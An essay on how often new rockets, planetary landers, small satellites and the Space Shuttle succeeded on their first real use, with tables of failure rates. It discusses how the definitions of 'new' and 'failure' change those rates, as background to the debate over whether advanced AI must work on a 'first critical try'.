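# How often new complex systems work on the first attempt, and what that implies for AI

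## What counts as a first attempt, and as success

Records of how new rockets, computer programs, drugs and dams fared on their first real use go back decades. When one of them failed, its builders could usually study the failure and try again. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a powerful enough AI system could fail so badly that nobody would be able to correct the mistake. If a new AI system had to work without later correction, how much confidence would the history of other new systems justify?

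*Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, a question on an online forum, starts from how rarely software works the first time and calls this "a powerful outside view argument". An outside view is a judgement about one case based on the record of similar cases rather than its own details. The strength of this argument depends on what people count as a first attempt and as a success, which is harder to decide than it looks.

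A *base rate* is the share of past cases of a given kind that had some outcome, and the *reference class* is the set of cases used to calculate it. Any event belongs to many such sets. A new underwater robot is a robot, a vessel and perhaps its maker's first product, and these groups may fail at different rates. The philosopher Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. Hájek also argues that the problem affects other views of probability besides the one that treats it as a frequency in past data, so an analyst cannot avoid it by calling the estimate a personal degree of belief.

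### Attempts, and what makes one critical

A *first attempt* is the first use of a complete new system under the real conditions it was built for, even if it was tested beforehand. Most technology improves after that point by *iterative correction*, in which people find faults in use, fix them and try again. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) argues that superhuman AI might allow no second chance. It contrasts this with ordinary engineering, where an engineer can build another toaster if the first design has a flaw, and a programmer can rewrite a line and run the program again. Yudkowsky thinks engineers would manage far less if they had only one try, which is hard to dispute.

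A *critical attempt* is one whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Writers on AI call the first of these the "first critical try". An attempt can be first without being critical, as when a company loses the first unit of a new product and builds a second. Even the tenth use of a familiar machine may be critical.

An attempt is "critical" if its failure would leave no chance to learn from the mistake, however unlikely that failure is. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the example of sipping from a newly bought bottle of water. The sip is critical because the drinker would not survive to learn from it if the bottle held deadly poison, but nobody worries because the chance of poison is so small. Base rates might help estimate how likely a critical attempt is to fail.

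Whether an attempt is critical also depends on whose attempts we count. In August 1993 NASA lost contact with Mars Observer shortly before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky grants that the mission was a single shot only for the managers and scientists who had staked part of their careers on it. Humanity could still send other probes. The record of lost probes therefore includes only attempts that were critical for some people. It could not include a failed attempt that was critical for everyone, because no one would be left to record it.

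### Three kinds of failure

"It failed" can mean at least three things. In a *performance failure*, the system does not do what it was built to do. In a *harmful failure*, it injures people or destroys things other than itself. In an *unrecoverable failure*, neither the system nor its effects can be put right.

To see the difference, suppose thirty towns build robot dredgers, each with its own new design, to clear silt from behind a dam. The first runs go as follows.

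| Result of the first run | Dredgers | Performance failure | Harmful failure | Unrecoverable failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the silt, damages nothing | 18 | no | no | no |
| Clears the silt, but the mud kills fish downstream | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Stalls, and the town hauls it out | 7 | yes | no | no |
| Leaves the silt and breaks a sluice gate, which floods some fields | 2 | yes | yes | no |
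| Leaves the silt and bursts the dam, which drowns a village | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Total failures | 30 runs | 10 (33%) | 5 (17%) | 1 (3%) |

A journalist could correctly report that a third of new dredgers fail on their first run, and the manufacturers could correctly reply that 29 of the 30 first runs did no damage that a town couldn't repair. They are using different definitions of failure. Ten runs were performance failures, five were harmful and one was unrecoverable, with the burst dam counted in all three groups. Using the 33% figure as the chance of a drowned village overstates that risk by a factor of ten. A town that only wants its silt cleared would underestimate its chance of a failed run by the same factor if it relied on the 3% figure.

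The dredgers that killed the fish did exactly what their builders asked, so a system can cause harm even when it performs as intended. Engineers who study dependable computing have long distinguished harmful failures from performance failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. By these definitions, a dredger that is never used is safe, but it isn't reliable because it provides no service.

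Their taxonomy also grades failures by how the harm compares with the benefit that correct service would have brought. In a minor failure, the two are about equal. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude greater, or too great to compare. A catastrophic failure is similar to an unrecoverable one, but a failure can be either without being the other. People may later rebuild a district that a flood ruined, and a prototype that sinks in a deep lake is gone for good but may matter little.

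Judging success also requires deciding what the system was built to do. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against the system's function rather than its written specification, because a specification can itself be wrong. If a dredger meets every clause of its contract but poisons the river, the contract is at fault, and the town may not notice until fish die. Avižienis and colleagues accept that, under this definition, failures can be "subjective and disputable".

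Builders have an obvious interest in having their attempts counted as successes. *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025), a survey of small commercial rockets, quotes Peter Beck, the head of Rocket Lab, on the coming first flight of its Neutron rocket. Beck promised that nobody would hear "some rubbish about clearing the pad being a success", meaning that the rocket would have to do more than rise clear of the launch platform. His remark makes sense only because other companies do claim success on such terms. The survey also records that a Spanish firm described its rocket as the first private European one to reach space, after a flight that peaked at 46 kilometres, less than half the height of the usual boundary. The best protection is to judge an attempt by the aim its builders declared beforehand. This is imperfect, because a cautious builder can declare a modest aim, and one of two identical flights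 may then count as a success and the other as a failure.

### Degrees of newness, and two hard cases

No system is wholly new. The Aerospace Corporation's *Objective Reuse of Heritage Products* (2013) ideally reserves the label "heritage" for items with the same design, components, materials, processes and manufacturer as their predecessors. An item can differ from its predecessor in any or all of these respects, and no natural line separates an old product with changes from a new one.

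NASA's scale of technology readiness levels runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in flight. A proven system that moves into a different design and environment drops from 9 to 5, at least at first, under *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to NASA's systems engineering handbook. Assessors may raise it to 6 or 7, but not to 9, if analysis shows that the new environment is close enough to the old one.

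Complexity is also a matter of degree, but it is harder to measure, and there is no direct way to do so. It grows with the number of parts and the ways they can affect one another. NASA relies on the combined judgement of experienced engineers to assess how complex it is to join parts into a whole. Such judgements tend to be too low, and Avižienis and colleagues attribute most project failures during development to underestimating how complex the system would be.

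If every part of a rocket has flown before, but never together, its launch is still a first attempt by the definition above, because the complete system is new. Official practice in two unrelated fields is consistent with this. NASA rates a unit lower than its parts if nobody has yet integrated them, and how much lower depends on how complex the integration is. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a medicine can be legally new because it combines substances none of which is a new drug, or merely because it changes their proportions.

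This answer can make the term too broad to be useful. If any change of combination makes a system new, then almost every launch is a first attempt, since few rockets are exactly alike. Too strict a test leaves almost no cases to count. The sensible course is to choose a threshold, state it, and check how much the base rate changes under other thresholds. If it changes a great deal, the rate largely reflects the choice of threshold rather than the technology.

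The other hard case is a first use that follows full rehearsals. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as proof that people sometimes get complex technical things right on the first try. In Carlsmith's account, they generally do this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real ones that the lessons carry over. The landing counts as a successful first attempt despite the rehearsals, because the definition depends on real conditions and nobody had landed on the Moon before.

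Yudkowsky uses Mars Observer to show how much a rehearsal can miss. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, gathered in the feed lines over eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests in a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber on the ground would not have reproduced those eleven months. The two examples establish that lessons from practice sometimes carry over and sometimes do not, but they cannot establish how often. The two writers disagree about that mainly because they have different expectations about AI.

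Any base rate of success on first attempts describes systems that had already been through whatever rehearsals their builders thought worth paying for, not untested ideas. A rate from a field that rehearses for years will therefore overstate the chances of a newcomer that rehearses for weeks, even if both are plainly making a first attempt.

### Gaps and distortions in the records

Many projects end before they attempt a launch. Kulu lists 216 small rockets, but only 105 if we exclude those that are cancelled, dormant or only concepts. Klotz's *Small-Satellite Launcher Head Count Climbs To 164* reports an earlier census by the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, which found that 46 of 164 programmes were effectively defunct and only ten vehicles were in operation. A table of first launches omits nearly all of the projects that ended early, so it suffers from *survivorship bias*, the distortion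 that comes from studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be seen.

Whether the omission matters depends on the question. Suppose that fifteen more towns had started building a dredger but given up before its first run. Of the machines that ran, 20 out of 30 cleared their silt, or 67%. Of the projects that began, 20 out of 45 did, or 44%. The 67% is the relevant rate for a town with a finished machine, while a town still deciding whether to start needs the 44%. If the fifteen gave up because their designs were poor, the 67% is the success rate of builders who scrap poor designs, and a builder under too much pressure to scrap anything should expect to do worse.

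Not every abandoned project should count as a serious attempt. The person who compiled the Northrop Grumman census told SpaceNews that some of the defunct rocket programmes had been three graduates in a garage with a website and some slides. At the other extreme, Avižienis and colleagues describe an American air traffic control system that wasted $1.5 billion and never entered service. They call this a complete development failure, meaning that the project ended before the system was accepted for use. An analyst has to decide how substantial a project must be to count as an attempt.

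Other failures went unreported. The Soviet Union gave the name Kosmos to a long series of satellites and, according to RussianSpaceWeb, also to planetary probes that reached Earth orbit but failed to leave it. According to The Space Review's *Lies, damned lies, and cover stories*, the standard Soviet announcement gave a date, an orbit and a vague assurance that all systems were working. Outsiders had to work out the truth from scraps of official data and amateur tracking. Companies are less secretive, but Kulu warns that much of the data on small rockets comes from their press releases, and that they rarely announce bad news.

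Memory distorts the count too. People who list first attempts from memory recall the explosions and the triumphs, and forget the machine that worked poorly for a month before its owner quietly replaced it. In the debate about AI, Yudkowsky cites two lost spacecraft and the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940, while Carlsmith cites the Moon landing. These examples are good evidence that such outcomes can happen, but almost no evidence of how often they do, because they weren't drawn from a list of all comparable projects. Adding more famous cases to either side would not help. A list that somebody compiled without knowing the outcomes would, such as a register of every launch or every licence application.

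Even a complete and honest list of cases leaves much doubt about the true failure rate if it holds only a few dozen. Ten failures in thirty runs would be unsurprising whether the true rate were one in five or nearly one in two. Estimates for rare outcomes are the least reliable. If one of the thirty runs ended in unrecoverable failure, one more burst dam among them would have doubled that rate.

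## First flights of new rockets, and how the definition of "new" changes the rate

Rocket launches have one of the most complete records of any complex technology. A launch to orbit is hard to hide, independent observers log almost every attempt, and the result is usually clear within hours. *Satellite statistics*, from Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 7,390 attempts to reach orbit, of which 403 failed, or about 5%. The failure rate has been lower recently, with eight failures in 286 attempts in 2026 up to 5 December.

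New rockets do far worse. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* includes a table of rockets introduced since 2010, with data from the commercial launch database Seradata.

| Flight | Flights made | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Second | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| Third | 18 | 1 | 6% |
| Fourth | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| Fifth | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The number of rockets shrinks from 40 to 12, because some were too recent to have flown again and others were abandoned after failing. Engineers may therefore not learn from their mistakes as quickly as it appears.

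Twelve rockets made all five flights, and following only those twelve helps separate learning from the effect of weaker rockets dropping out. Four of them (33%) failed on their first flight, so part of the fall from 45% comes from rockets dropping out. The same twelve failed only three times in their next 48 flights, so they did improve. Even this comparison slightly overstates their improvement, because a rocket that kept failing would probably not have reached a fifth flight.

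Rockets that failed on their first flight also failed more often on their second. Of the 26 rockets that flew twice, 13 failed the first time, and five of those failed again. Two of the 13 that succeeded the first time failed on their second flight. These numbers are too small to prove much.

### Newcomers, old hands and inherited designs

The 45% mixes start-ups launching their first rocket with agencies that have launched rockets for decades. The Space Review's *First flight facts* (2006) separates the two groups for January 1980 to March 2002. It leaves out earlier rockets because almost nobody knew how to build one at the start of the space age. It treats a rocket as new if its makers did not derive it directly from an existing one, even if the two share some parts.

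By that definition, 14 of 29 first flights (48%) failed. The failure rate was 33% for experienced developers and 73% for newcomers, which is consistent with six failures in 18 flights and eight in 11. Newcomers failed on 57% of their second flights and 33% of their third. The Space Review attributes this decline as much to firms giving up after early losses as to firms learning from them.

Performance failures range from an explosion on the launch pad to a working satellite in a poor orbit. About 6% of all launches since 1980 failed in this broad sense, but only about 3% never reached orbit.

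Deciding which rockets descend from others is also hard. In *Our rockets always blow up*, Day (2006) listed the first orbital attempt of each rocket family since 1957 and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. Day wanted to correct the belief that most new rockets fail. In *First flight success isn't the whole story*, Hill (2006) replied that many of the successful rockets were not really new. Nine of the 25 had clear ancestors, such as the Atlas B, which improved on a missile that took three tries to fly properly.

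Without those nine, failures outnumber successes by 21 to 16. But Hill traced the origins of only the successes. The Thor Able, listed as a failure, was also built on an existing missile. A fair recount would remove inherited designs from both the successes and the failures, and the rate might stay close to Day's figure.

Small samples can also create false trends. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) reported that 11 of the 22 brand-new rockets introduced since 1990 had failed on their first flight, but only 3 of the 10 introduced since 2000, and concluded that first flights were becoming more reliable. About half of the new rockets that debuted between then and early 2025 failed on their first flight.

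### Why NASA's study found a rate of one in ten

Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new launch vehicles, a much lower rate of about 1 in 10. Allowing for chance, they put the average between 1 in 16 and 1 in 7. Their figure and the 48% can both be right because they describe different sets of flights.

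One difference is that Cross and Vesely excluded newcomers, counting only developers with at least five earlier successful launches. In the 1980 to 2002 data, excluding newcomers lowers the rate from 48% to 33%, which accounts for less than half of the gap.

They also combined first and second flights to get a larger sample. This cannot explain the lower failure rate, because in the earlier count experienced developers' second flights failed 38% of the time, slightly more often than their first flights.

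Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how they defined "new". They counted a rocket as new if it had a new engine, a different upper stage or a different set of strap-on boosters. The American Atlas 5 and Delta 4 rockets each appear nine times in their data, once for every version, while Day's list includes each once. Many of the 151 flights were therefore of rockets very similar to ones that already worked.

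To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that 21 of the 151 flights used wholly new rockets and that a third of those, seven, failed. The other 130 flights would then have had eight failures, a rate of 6%, which is about the average for all launches. Nationality and date may also explain some of the difference, since the rockets in the study's chart are all American and the data run to 2017.

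The right rate to use depends on the rocket and the company building it. A company that adds two boosters to a proven design can reasonably start from 1 in 10. A start-up with its first rocket should start from something much closer to the newcomers' 73%, and quoting NASA's figure would badly mislead its customers.

### First flights since April 2025

Whether a recent Vulcan loss counts as a first-flight failure depends on the definition of "new". On 15 November 2026 a Vulcan rocket failed with 40 Amazon satellites aboard, the first outright failure for its maker, according to CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (2026). Wall (2026), in *ULA lost a Vulcan Centaur rocket 10 minutes after launch*, reported early signs of low booster performance just after liftoff. Vulcan had first flown, successfully, in January 2024, so most tables would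 not count this as a first flight. But the version with six strap-on boosters had never flown before, so this was a first flight by Cross and Vesely's definition.

The table below sorts the first flights from April 2025 to early December 2026 in the same way. It leaves out Russia's Soyuz-5 and the third version of SpaceX's Starship, because tallies of orbital launches omit their first flights.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
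|---|---|---|
| New rockets | Zhuque-3, Long March 12A, Kinetica 2, Long March 12B, Long March 10B, Vikram-1, Pallas-1 | Eris, HANBIT-Nano, Ceres-2, Tianlong-3 |
| New versions of existing rockets | H3 (three versions), Ariane 6 (two versions), Vulcan with four boosters, Soyuz-2.1b with Volga upper stage, Zhuque-2E Block 2 | Vulcan with six boosters |

Four of the 11 new rockets failed (36%), as did one of the nine new versions (11%), for a combined rate of 25%. The 36% depends on a judgement to count the Long March 12A and 12B as new rockets, although they share a name with a rocket that flew in 2024. Counting them as new versions raises the rate for new rockets to 44%. With so few flights, the agreement with the older figures of 45% and 1 in 10 may be partly luck.

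A successful first flight can also give a misleading picture of a rocket. Blue Origin's New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight in January 2025, but its third flight failed (The Space Review, 2026). In May 2026 another New Glenn exploded on its pad during an engine test, a week before a planned launch (Spaceflight Now, *Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral*, 2026). Tables of first flights record New Glenn as a success, and tables of launches omit the explosion because the rocket was not taking off.

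### How risk falls as a rocket flies

*Reliability growth* is the fall in failure rate as engineers find and fix faults over successive attempts. Cross and Vesely estimate it for an imaginary rocket with two stages, five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid boosters. They start with how often each kind of part failed on past first and second flights. First-stage engines, for example, failed twice in 203 uses, and upper-stage engines three times in 148.

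The imaginary rocket succeeds only if every part works. Multiplying the chances that each part works gives about 87%, which leaves a 13% risk of failure, or roughly 1 in 7. The risk is higher than the 1 in 10 average because this rocket has more engines than most. The estimated risk falls to 1 in 14 after one flight, 1 in 21 after two and 1 in 75 after ten.

These figures are estimates rather than observed rates, and they assume that no flight fails. Real rockets have improved more slowly. In the 1980 to 2002 data, new rockets failed at least twice as often as the average rocket on each of their first eight flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) found that the risk of loss for the Space Shuttle and three older rocket families typically took about 40 flights to halve, compared with one flight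 in Cross and Vesely's table.

Part of the difference is that the older rockets did fail along the way. A more basic reason to be careful with a run of successes is that a successful flight justifies more confidence in a rocket without changing the rocket itself. A fault that causes disaster on one flight in ten is just as likely to do so after nine good flights, unless somebody notices and fixes it.

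*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses three decades of experience to recalculate the Space Shuttle's risk at important points in the programme. The risk fell in steps, mostly after the Challenger and Columbia disasters. It barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main dangers.

Changes to a design can also make it more dangerous. In the late 1990s, a regulator's directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

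### Why the forecasts for the Shuttle were too low

Engineers often estimate the risk of a complex system with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the ways it could fail, estimate the probability of each from data on its components, and combine the results. This worked poorly for new rockets. Cross and Vesely explain that these assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have exposed its early faults. They tend to miss or underestimate design errors, poor quality control and installation mistakes.

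They also miss dangers that arise between parts. Benjamin and colleagues cite the two Shuttle disasters. On Challenger, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster and struck the external fuel tank. On Columbia, foam from its external tank punctured the wing. Engineers had not designed either interaction, so a model built from the designed connections was unlikely to include them. Testing the parts separately would not have revealed them. Flight tests of the whole vehicle might have, but they cost too much to repeat often enough to find rare faults.

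Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much these surprises mattered by comparing a vehicle's total early risk with the part that engineers knew about and understood. The total was about ten times the understood part for the Soviet Soyuz family, about five times for the Shuttle just before its 25th flight, and about three times for Atlas.

For the American Delta rocket it was close to one. Delta's designers started from the Thor rocket, which failed in five of ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Thor's launches had already exposed most of the problems Delta would otherwise have had. This is good evidence that inheriting a design lowers risk, and it helps explain why modified rockets do so much better than new ones.

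Early estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle varied widely. Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger inquiry, found that managers put it at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of two earlier formal studies, one put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the other put it at 1 in 35.

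In hindsight, NASA put the chance of disaster on the first shuttle flight at 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper report on NASA's analysis that gave odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. The 1 in 12 figure may be lower than 1 in 9 because it allows for ejection seats, which only the earliest crews had.

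Risk estimates made in hindsight can also be too high. The Shuttle completed its first 24 flights without a disaster, but if the risks in the newspaper report are right, it had only about a 7% chance of doing so. NASA may have been very lucky, or its analysts may have given too much weight to accidents they knew had happened. Even a risk of 1 in 20, though, would have been five times the engineers' estimate and 5,000 times the managers'.

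Those 24 safe flights probably did harm by making people more confident. Feynman observed that officials often accepted a known weakness because earlier flights had survived it. Extending the pattern in Cross and Vesely's table to 24 successes in a row gives a risk of about 1 in 170 for Challenger's final flight. Other faults went unnoticed. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes a software error that could have killed the crew during a rare kind of emergency. It flew on two dozen missions before programmers found it in March 1986, after the Challenger accident.

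A safety officer counted past flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. The count included old and unproven rockets, and many people at NASA must have thought the comparison with the Shuttle unfair, but it came much closer to the later estimate of the Shuttle's risk than the managers' estimates did. The Shuttle's programme manager said in 2011 that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, which is true of the particular faults but less true of the overall risk.

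### When a lost rocket counts as progress

The German company Isar Aerospace launched its first Spectrum rocket from Norway on 30 March 2025. The rocket lost control, fell into the sea after about 30 seconds and exploded. Isar's chief executive, Daniel Metzler, called the flight "a great success", citing the ignition, the liftoff and the half-minute in the air. Slingshot counted the flight as a failure despite his assessment.

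Metzler's view reflects what engineers often call "fail fast", in which a company builds a rocket cheaply, flies it early, studies what goes wrong and tries again. This makes sense if the worst faults come from interactions that appear only when a complete rocket flies. The first Spectrum carried instruments instead of a customer's satellite, so Isar did treat the flight as a test. The second Spectrum put five small satellites into orbit in September 2026, according to Space Daily's *Europe has launched satellites aboard its own rockets for decades* (2026).

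SpaceX has taken the same approach with Starship on a much larger scale. The newsletter Payload (2025) credited Starship's five test flights that year with steady progress "despite some spectacular midair failures". In November 2026 SpaceX caught a returning Starship upper stage for the first time. But a company needs enough money to survive the failures this approach involves. The American start-up ABL lost its RS-1 rocket on its first flight and later left the launch business, according to Kulu.

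Metzler may be right that the flight was worth making, but it should still count as a failure in any base rate for reaching orbit. Existing counts are inconsistent about such flights. Slingshot's table includes Spectrum but not Starship, and Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends* reports nine failures to reach orbit in 2025, excluding three unsuccessful Starship tests that it treats as experiments.

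The approach also affects how well the 45% applies to someone who has only one try. A company that can afford to lose its first rocket will spend less on preventing the loss, so the rate partly reflects how much failure builders are willing to accept. A builder with no second chance would presumably test for longer and do better.

It is hard to know how much higher stakes improve the odds of a successful first flight. Experienced developers had reputations to protect between 1980 and 2002, and a third of their new rockets still failed on the first flight. The Shuttle is a more demanding test because NASA put two astronauts on its first launch. NASA later estimated that they had a 1 in 12 chance of dying.

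## Spacecraft and other attempts that cannot be repaired once begun

The Hubble Space Telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror, and astronauts fitted corrective optics three years later. Nobody could make such a repair to its successor, the James Webb Space Telescope, which works about four times as far away as the Moon. At such distances, a fault that a technician on Earth would fix in a minute, such as a loose battery lead, can end the mission. Many spacecraft failures are unrecoverable only because nobody can reach the spacecraft to repair it.

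Engineers can still send new software to a spacecraft by radio, and they have saved many spacecraft that way. But this works only while the receiver, antenna, computer and power supply are working, and a bad update can disable one of them. In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years, controllers sent it an update to spare its ageing battery. According to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

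Builders also lose most of the evidence of why an attempt failed. If a probe stops transmitting near Mars, they have no wreckage to examine and may never learn what to change in the next one.

### First landings on Mars and the Moon

Controllers on Earth cannot help a spacecraft while it lands on Mars, because a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. The Moon is close enough for them to watch a landing as it happens, but they have little time to intervene. The table lists the first lander that each country, agency or private group launched.

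| Builder | First lander | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mars** | | | |
| Soviet Union | Unnamed probe | 1962 | Never left Earth orbit |
| United States | Viking 1 | 1976 | Success |
| Britain | Beagle 2 | 2003 | Landed, but never made contact |
| European Space Agency | Schiaparelli | 2016 | Crashed |
| China | Tianwen-1 | 2021 | Success |
| **Moon, governments** | | | |
| Soviet Union | Unnamed probe | 1963 | Never left Earth orbit |
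| United States | Surveyor 1 | 1966 | Success |
| China | Chang'e 3 | 2013 | Success |
| India | Vikram | 2019 | Crashed |
| Japan | Omotenashi | 2022 | Lost contact on the way |
| **Moon, private groups** | | | |
| SpaceIL (Israel) | Beresheet | 2019 | Crashed |
| ispace (Japan) | Hakuto-R | 2023 | Crashed |
| Astrobotic (US) | Peregrine | 2024 | Leaked propellant, never reached the Moon |
| Intuitive Machines (US) | Odysseus | 2024 | Landed and tipped over, but sent some data |
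| Firefly (US) | Blue Ghost | 2025 | Success |

Five of the 15 landers clearly succeeded (33%), and Odysseus partly did. The rate rises to five in 11 (45%) if we leave out the four that never began a descent. It falls to four in 15 (27%) if we count Ranger 3 as the first American attempt to land on the Moon. Ranger 3 carried a capsule designed to survive a rough landing, but it missed the Moon in 1962.

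Trying again has helped some builders of Moon landers more than others. India landed on its second attempt, in 2023. The Soviet Union needed about a dozen attempts before Luna 9 landed in 1966. Both companies that have tried twice, ispace and Intuitive Machines, did no better the second time. Russia crashed a lander in 2023, 47 years after the last Soviet success on the Moon, so a country may lose its expertise soon after its experienced engineers retire.

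*Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch* (Dinner, 2026) describes Firefly's landing as the first completely successful moon landing by a company. It may remain the only one for some time. NASA had hoped for four commercial landings in 2026, but none of the four landers had launched by late October (Foust, 2026, *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*). China also postponed its Chang'e-7 mission hours before the planned liftoff.

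Only one of the four commercial landers, Griffin-1, was still due to launch in 2026. NASA (2026) reports that it passed a series of tests, including one in a chamber that simulates the vacuum and temperatures of space. Four more commercial landers should follow in 2027, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026).

### Small satellites and first-time builders

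Fifteen landers are too few to give a precise rate. Small satellites provide hundreds of cases, and their builders can't reach them after launch either. *Small-Satellite Mission Failure Rates* (Jacklin, 2019), a NASA study, covers those launched between 2000 and 2016. It includes only the first of each mass-produced design, so nearly all the satellites in it were first attempts.

Of the 522 satellites that reached orbit, 322 succeeded, 49 partly failed and 151 failed (29%). Counting partial failures raises the failure rate to 38%. Jacklin's figure is 35% because it averages the yearly rates, which gives the six satellites of 2004 as much weight as the 88 of 2013. Launch failures add about six percentage points.

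Some of the recorded failures were probably successes. Jacklin found no news or papers about some satellites after launch and presumed that they had failed. That is often reasonable, since universities like to publish good results. But Swartwout, an engineer at Saint Louis University who has tracked student satellites for years, rates at least three of these satellites as having met their main aims (*Reliving 24 Years in the Next 12 Minutes*, 2018).

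Errors in the other direction, with failures counted as successes, are also likely. Jacklin notes that universities tend to call a dead satellite a success because the students who built it learned from the work. That is a fair reason to value the project, but counting it as a success doesn't help anyone estimate whether the next satellite will work.

The smallest satellites seem to account for most of the failures. Xu, Brito and colleagues found that satellites above about 10 kilograms were roughly 98% reliable once in orbit, while smaller ones often failed early. They measured whether satellites survived, not whether they achieved their aims, so their figure is not directly comparable with Jacklin's.

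Many of the smallest spacecraft are CubeSats, which are built from one or more standard ten-centimetre cubes. Swartwout (2013), in *The First One Hundred CubeSats*, found that nearly half of university CubeSats failed after reaching orbit, compared with fewer than a fifth of those from industry. The Aerospace Corporation similarly reports that 45% of CubeSats from academia and 77% of those from companies operated for at least 60 days.

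Experience makes a large difference among universities too. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Half of All First-Time CubeSat Projects End in Failure*, first-time builders succeed about half the time, and those on their second or third CubeSat succeed 75 to 80% of the time. Those figures come from Swartwout, whose university's first CubeSat reached orbit in 2013 but never responded to signals from the ground. Eight of the 13 CubeSats on that launch did not work.

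Swartwout's 2018 count, which leaves out launch failures, divides universities into three groups.

| Type of university | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| "Flagship", which its government has made a national centre for spacecraft engineering | 25% |
| Other, with four or more missions | Between the two |
| Other, with fewer than four missions | 65% |

As with rockets, weaker builders may drop out after a failure, so the universities that reach a second or fourth satellite may have been better from the start. Swartwout (2021), in *Small Satellite Reliability*, reports that 194 of 330 organisations had built only one CubeSat, and asks whether reaching four missions is a cause of success or an effect of it.

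The mix of builders may also explain why small satellites have become less reliable. In Jacklin's data, the share that failed at least partly rose from 29% in 2000–2008 to 42% in 2009–2016. Jacklin suggests that this happened because missions became harder and software testing did not keep up. But over the same years, inexperienced universities launched a growing share of student satellites. In *CubeSats and Mission Success*, Swartwout (2017) found that experienced builders of small satellites were improving while inexperienced ones were not, so the overall failure rate can rise even when many builders improve.

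Nearly half of the failures in the 2013 study involved faulty communications, power or computing, often because of mistakes such as an improperly connected battery. In another third, nobody ever heard from the satellite. Only two of 112 CubeSats failed for mechanical reasons. Swartwout thinks up to two-thirds of the failures happened because teams never ran the complete satellite on the ground as it would run in space.

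Inexperienced teams tend to assume that if every part works, the assembled satellite will work too, and they then run late. A CubeSat usually launches as a secondary payload, and the launch won't be delayed for it, so students cut the tests that come last, such as running the satellite for a week using only light from a bright lamp.

### How NASA lost Mars Observer

Lack of experience cannot explain the loss of Mars Observer in August 1993. The spacecraft had flown smoothly for eleven months, and the Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) thought its design was generally sound.

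The spacecraft carried a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact, so they had to stay apart until they reached the engine. Before the engine could fire, helium had to flow through tubing into both tanks to pressurise them. One-way valves were supposed to stop anything from flowing back.

The board thinks that oxidiser slowly leaked past those valves during the flight and collected in the tubing. On 21 August, small explosive charges opened the helium supply, and the gas probably pushed this oxidiser into tubing that held fuel. The mixture ignited and burst the tubing. Escaping propellant would then have set the spacecraft spinning and damaged its electronics. *Irretrievability* places the explosion at the engine's restart, but the engine was not due to fire for another 68 hours.

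Nobody saw any of this happen because the spacecraft had switched off its transmitter for the procedure. Engineers had worried that the shock of the charges might damage the transmitter. The board started with about 60 possible explanations and rejected any that could not silence the spacecraft within 14 minutes and keep it silent. It also rejected random faults, since one was unlikely to occur in those 14 minutes.

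The leak was the most probable explanation left, but the board did not consider it proven. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, left several other explanations open in its own review. According to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, an explosive device might have shot out of its valve "like a bullet" and hit the fuel tank, or a short circuit might have cut the power.

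If the leak was to blame, a precautionary delay in pressurising the tanks helped cause it. Engineers had planned to pressurise them five days after launch. In February 1992 managers postponed the step until the approach to Mars because other spacecraft had suffered problems after pressurising early, according to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994). The valves then had to hold for eleven months in deeper cold, instead of five days near Earth.

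Tests on Earth could have revealed the problem, even though no laboratory can provide eleven months of weightlessness. After the loss, laboratories measured how fast oxidiser passed through such valves and what happened when it met the fuel in tubing. Engineers had the equipment to run much the same tests before launch, but apparently nobody had asked whether the change of schedule made the valves unsuitable.

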